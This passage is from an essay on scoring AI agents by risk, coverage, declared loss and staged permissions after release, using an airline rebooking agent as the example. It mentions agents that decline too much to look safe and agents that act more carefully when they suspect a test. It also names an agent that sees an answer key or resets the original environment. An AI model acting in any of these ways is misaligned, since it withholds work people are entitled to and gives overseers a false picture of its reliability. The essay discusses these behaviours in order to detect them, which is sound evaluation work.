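Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. If A's forecasts did not distinguish successes from failures, the curve would be flat at about 6%, because each threshold would remove the same fraction of each. The faster risk falls as coverage shrinks, the more useful the forecasts are.

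*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing systems at matched coverage. At 75% coverage, A's risk is 2.7% and B's is 1.3%, so B still does better, although a difference of two failures could easily be due to chance. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage, and the area under the whole curve. The area is convenient for ranking, but it includes coverages at which no operator would run the agent.

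In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much the curve can matter. They work at Scale AI, which sells AI services, and tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patients' records. The agent gives a verdict and its confidence, and a rule determines which verdicts go to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach 76% reliability together with the clinicians, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%.

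### A declared loss

To choose a point on the curve, an operator has to state how bad a failure is. Let a success be worth 1, a failure cost L and an abstention be worth 0. The average value per task is then

coverage × (1 − risk × (1 + L))

With L = 20, agent A scores 188 − 12 × 20 = −52 over the 200 tasks, and B scores 148 − 2 × 20 = 108, which reverses their ranking by pass@1. By the break-even rule, an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is at least 20/21, or about 95%, and A's average is slightly below that. With a threshold of 97%, A would attempt only 100 tasks but score 79. The evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of tasks and score it on another, as Chatrath and colleagues do, because the threshold that scores best on any one sample does so partly by chance.

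The order of the two agents depends on L:

| Loss from a failure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 146 |
| 4 | 140 | 140 |
| 10 | 68 | 128 |
| 20 | −52 | 108 |
| 74 | −700 | 0 |
| 100 | −1,012 | −52 |

When L is 4, A's 40 extra successes exactly offset its ten extra failures. A is the better choice when L is below 4, and B is better when L is between 4 and 74. Above 74, the operator is better off using neither.

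A large L also makes the score less certain, because replacing one success with a failure lowers the score by L + 1 points. At L = 20, the 95% interval for B's lead of 160 points runs from roughly 10 to 310, if the two agents fail independently. A test large enough to measure pass@1 well may therefore be too small to measure the value of an attempt.

The evaluator has to grade failures by severity before adding them up, because using one loss for all of them can hide the most important fact, that some failures are much worse than others. Suppose that 11 of A's failures are wrong seats, each with a loss of 2, and the other is a lost booking, with a loss of 20. A then scores 146. If B's two failures are a lost booking and the disclosure of a customer's medical details, and the disclosure has a loss of 200, B scores −72.

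### The worst failures beside the average

An agent's average score can look good just because no severe failure happened to occur in the sample. Suppose that neither of B's two failures was severe. The sample-size formula in the previous section still puts the 95% upper limit on B's rate of severe failures at 2.0% of the tasks it takes on, or 1.5% of all tasks. If each severe failure subtracted more than about 36 from the score, failures at that rate would cancel B's average gain of 0.54 per task. The evaluator should publish the upper limit and the number of attempts used to calculate it.

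An operator may also refuse to let ordinary successes offset severe failures. Chatrath and colleagues let an operator require a minimum reliability and, separately, limit the losses in the worst cases. One measure of those losses is conditional value at risk, the average loss in, for example, the worst 5% of cases. With L = 20, A's worst ten tasks out of 200 are all failures, so its average loss is 20. B's worst ten are two failures and eight abstentions, so its average is 4. This measure reflects only losses that occurred in the sample, so it cannot replace the upper limit.

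### Judgements, refusals and rehearsals

Evaluators cannot objectively measure the loss to a stranded traveller, so they may choose different values of L. Pass@1 also involves a judgement about loss, because it scores a failure as no worse than an abstention, and few travellers would agree with that. Evaluators can address this by publishing scores over a range of losses, along with the points at which the ranking changes. An airline does not need to know whether a lost booking costs 15 or 30 times what a good one earns, since B scores higher in both cases. The people who would bear the loss should help choose the range.

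An agent can also look safe by declining too much. One that declines everything scores 0 and never fails, and one that declines every hard task can have a very low risk. Paired tests like those described earlier expose indiscriminate refusal, and comparing agents at matched coverage exposes one that looks better only because it attempts less. The evaluator can also give hard tasks a higher value when success on them matters more. Abstentions may need a penalty too, because somebody else has to do the work. In the example with L = 20, B stays ahead of A until the penalty for each abstention reaches 3.2, more than three times the reward for a success. An agent that reliably does only the easy half of a job can be worth having, as long as the report makes that limit clear.

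An agent that recognises the test is a harder problem. If it behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its score will be too high, and neither new tasks nor a larger sample will correct this. Tests that start from recorded real sessions, as OpenAI's simulated deployments did, are harder to recognise. An operator can also compare how often the agent asks or declines in the test with how often it does so on similar requests in its first weeks of use. A sharp drop after release would be a reason to distrust the test.

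Some agents may copy the environment and practise on the copy before they act. This is legitimate, despite its resemblance to best-of-k, if the agent will have the same opportunity in use. An engineer would rehearse a change to a database on a copy, and an agent that does the same is more useful. The evaluator should then score the whole procedure by the single attempt on the original, and take into account the time and compute spent on rehearsals. The agent must not see the answer key or reset the original, and it should give its forecast after the last rehearsal. An agent that rebooks flights can rehearse the order of its steps, but it can't rehearse whether someone else will buy the last window seat, so the evaluator should not give it a copy that predicts what other passengers will do.

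### Measurement after release

A test before release covers the requests that the evaluator thought of. An operator can continue the measurement in use by giving the agent limited permissions and widening them as evidence accumulates. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot to production, with stricter levels for agents that work alone. For an airline, the stages might look like this:

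| Stage | What the agent may do | What the airline counts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Propose changes while staff handle the request themselves | Proposed commit steps that would have done harm |
| Approval | Act once a person agrees | Wrong proposals, including those the person approved |
| Limited action | Change refundable bookings alone | Failures and the cost of repairing them |
| Wider action | Cancel non-refundable bookings alone | Severe failures, under a stopping rule |

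In the approval stage, the airline has to score the agent's proposals as well as the outcomes, because staff will catch some mistakes before approving them, which makes the agent look better than it is. The airline should also have the agent draft plans for a random sample of the requests it declines, and have staff check those plans to learn whether it was right to decline.

The airline should set the stopping rule before each stage begins. Suppose it allows 300 cancellations and withdraws permission at the first severe failure. An agent that fails severely once in 100 cancellations has a 5% chance of completing the stage, while one that fails severely once in 10,000 has a 97% chance. The rule also stops about a quarter of agents that fail severely once in 1,000. Whether that is too strict again depends on the loss from a severe failure.

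A stopping rule limits the damage only if somebody notices the failure quickly. If the agent makes 100 cancellations a day, 1% of them fail severely, and customers take three days to complain, the agent will cause about three more severe failures before the airline stops it. A limit of ten cancellations a day would reduce that to 0.3, but the stage would last a month.

Success at one stage is weak evidence about the next. An agent with a clean record on refundable bookings has not yet faced the decision that matters for nonrefundable ones, so the count of severe failures has to restart when the permission changes. It also has to restart when the developer replaces the model. Chatrath and colleagues similarly tie each result to the agent, the work and the oversight rules under which they obtained it.
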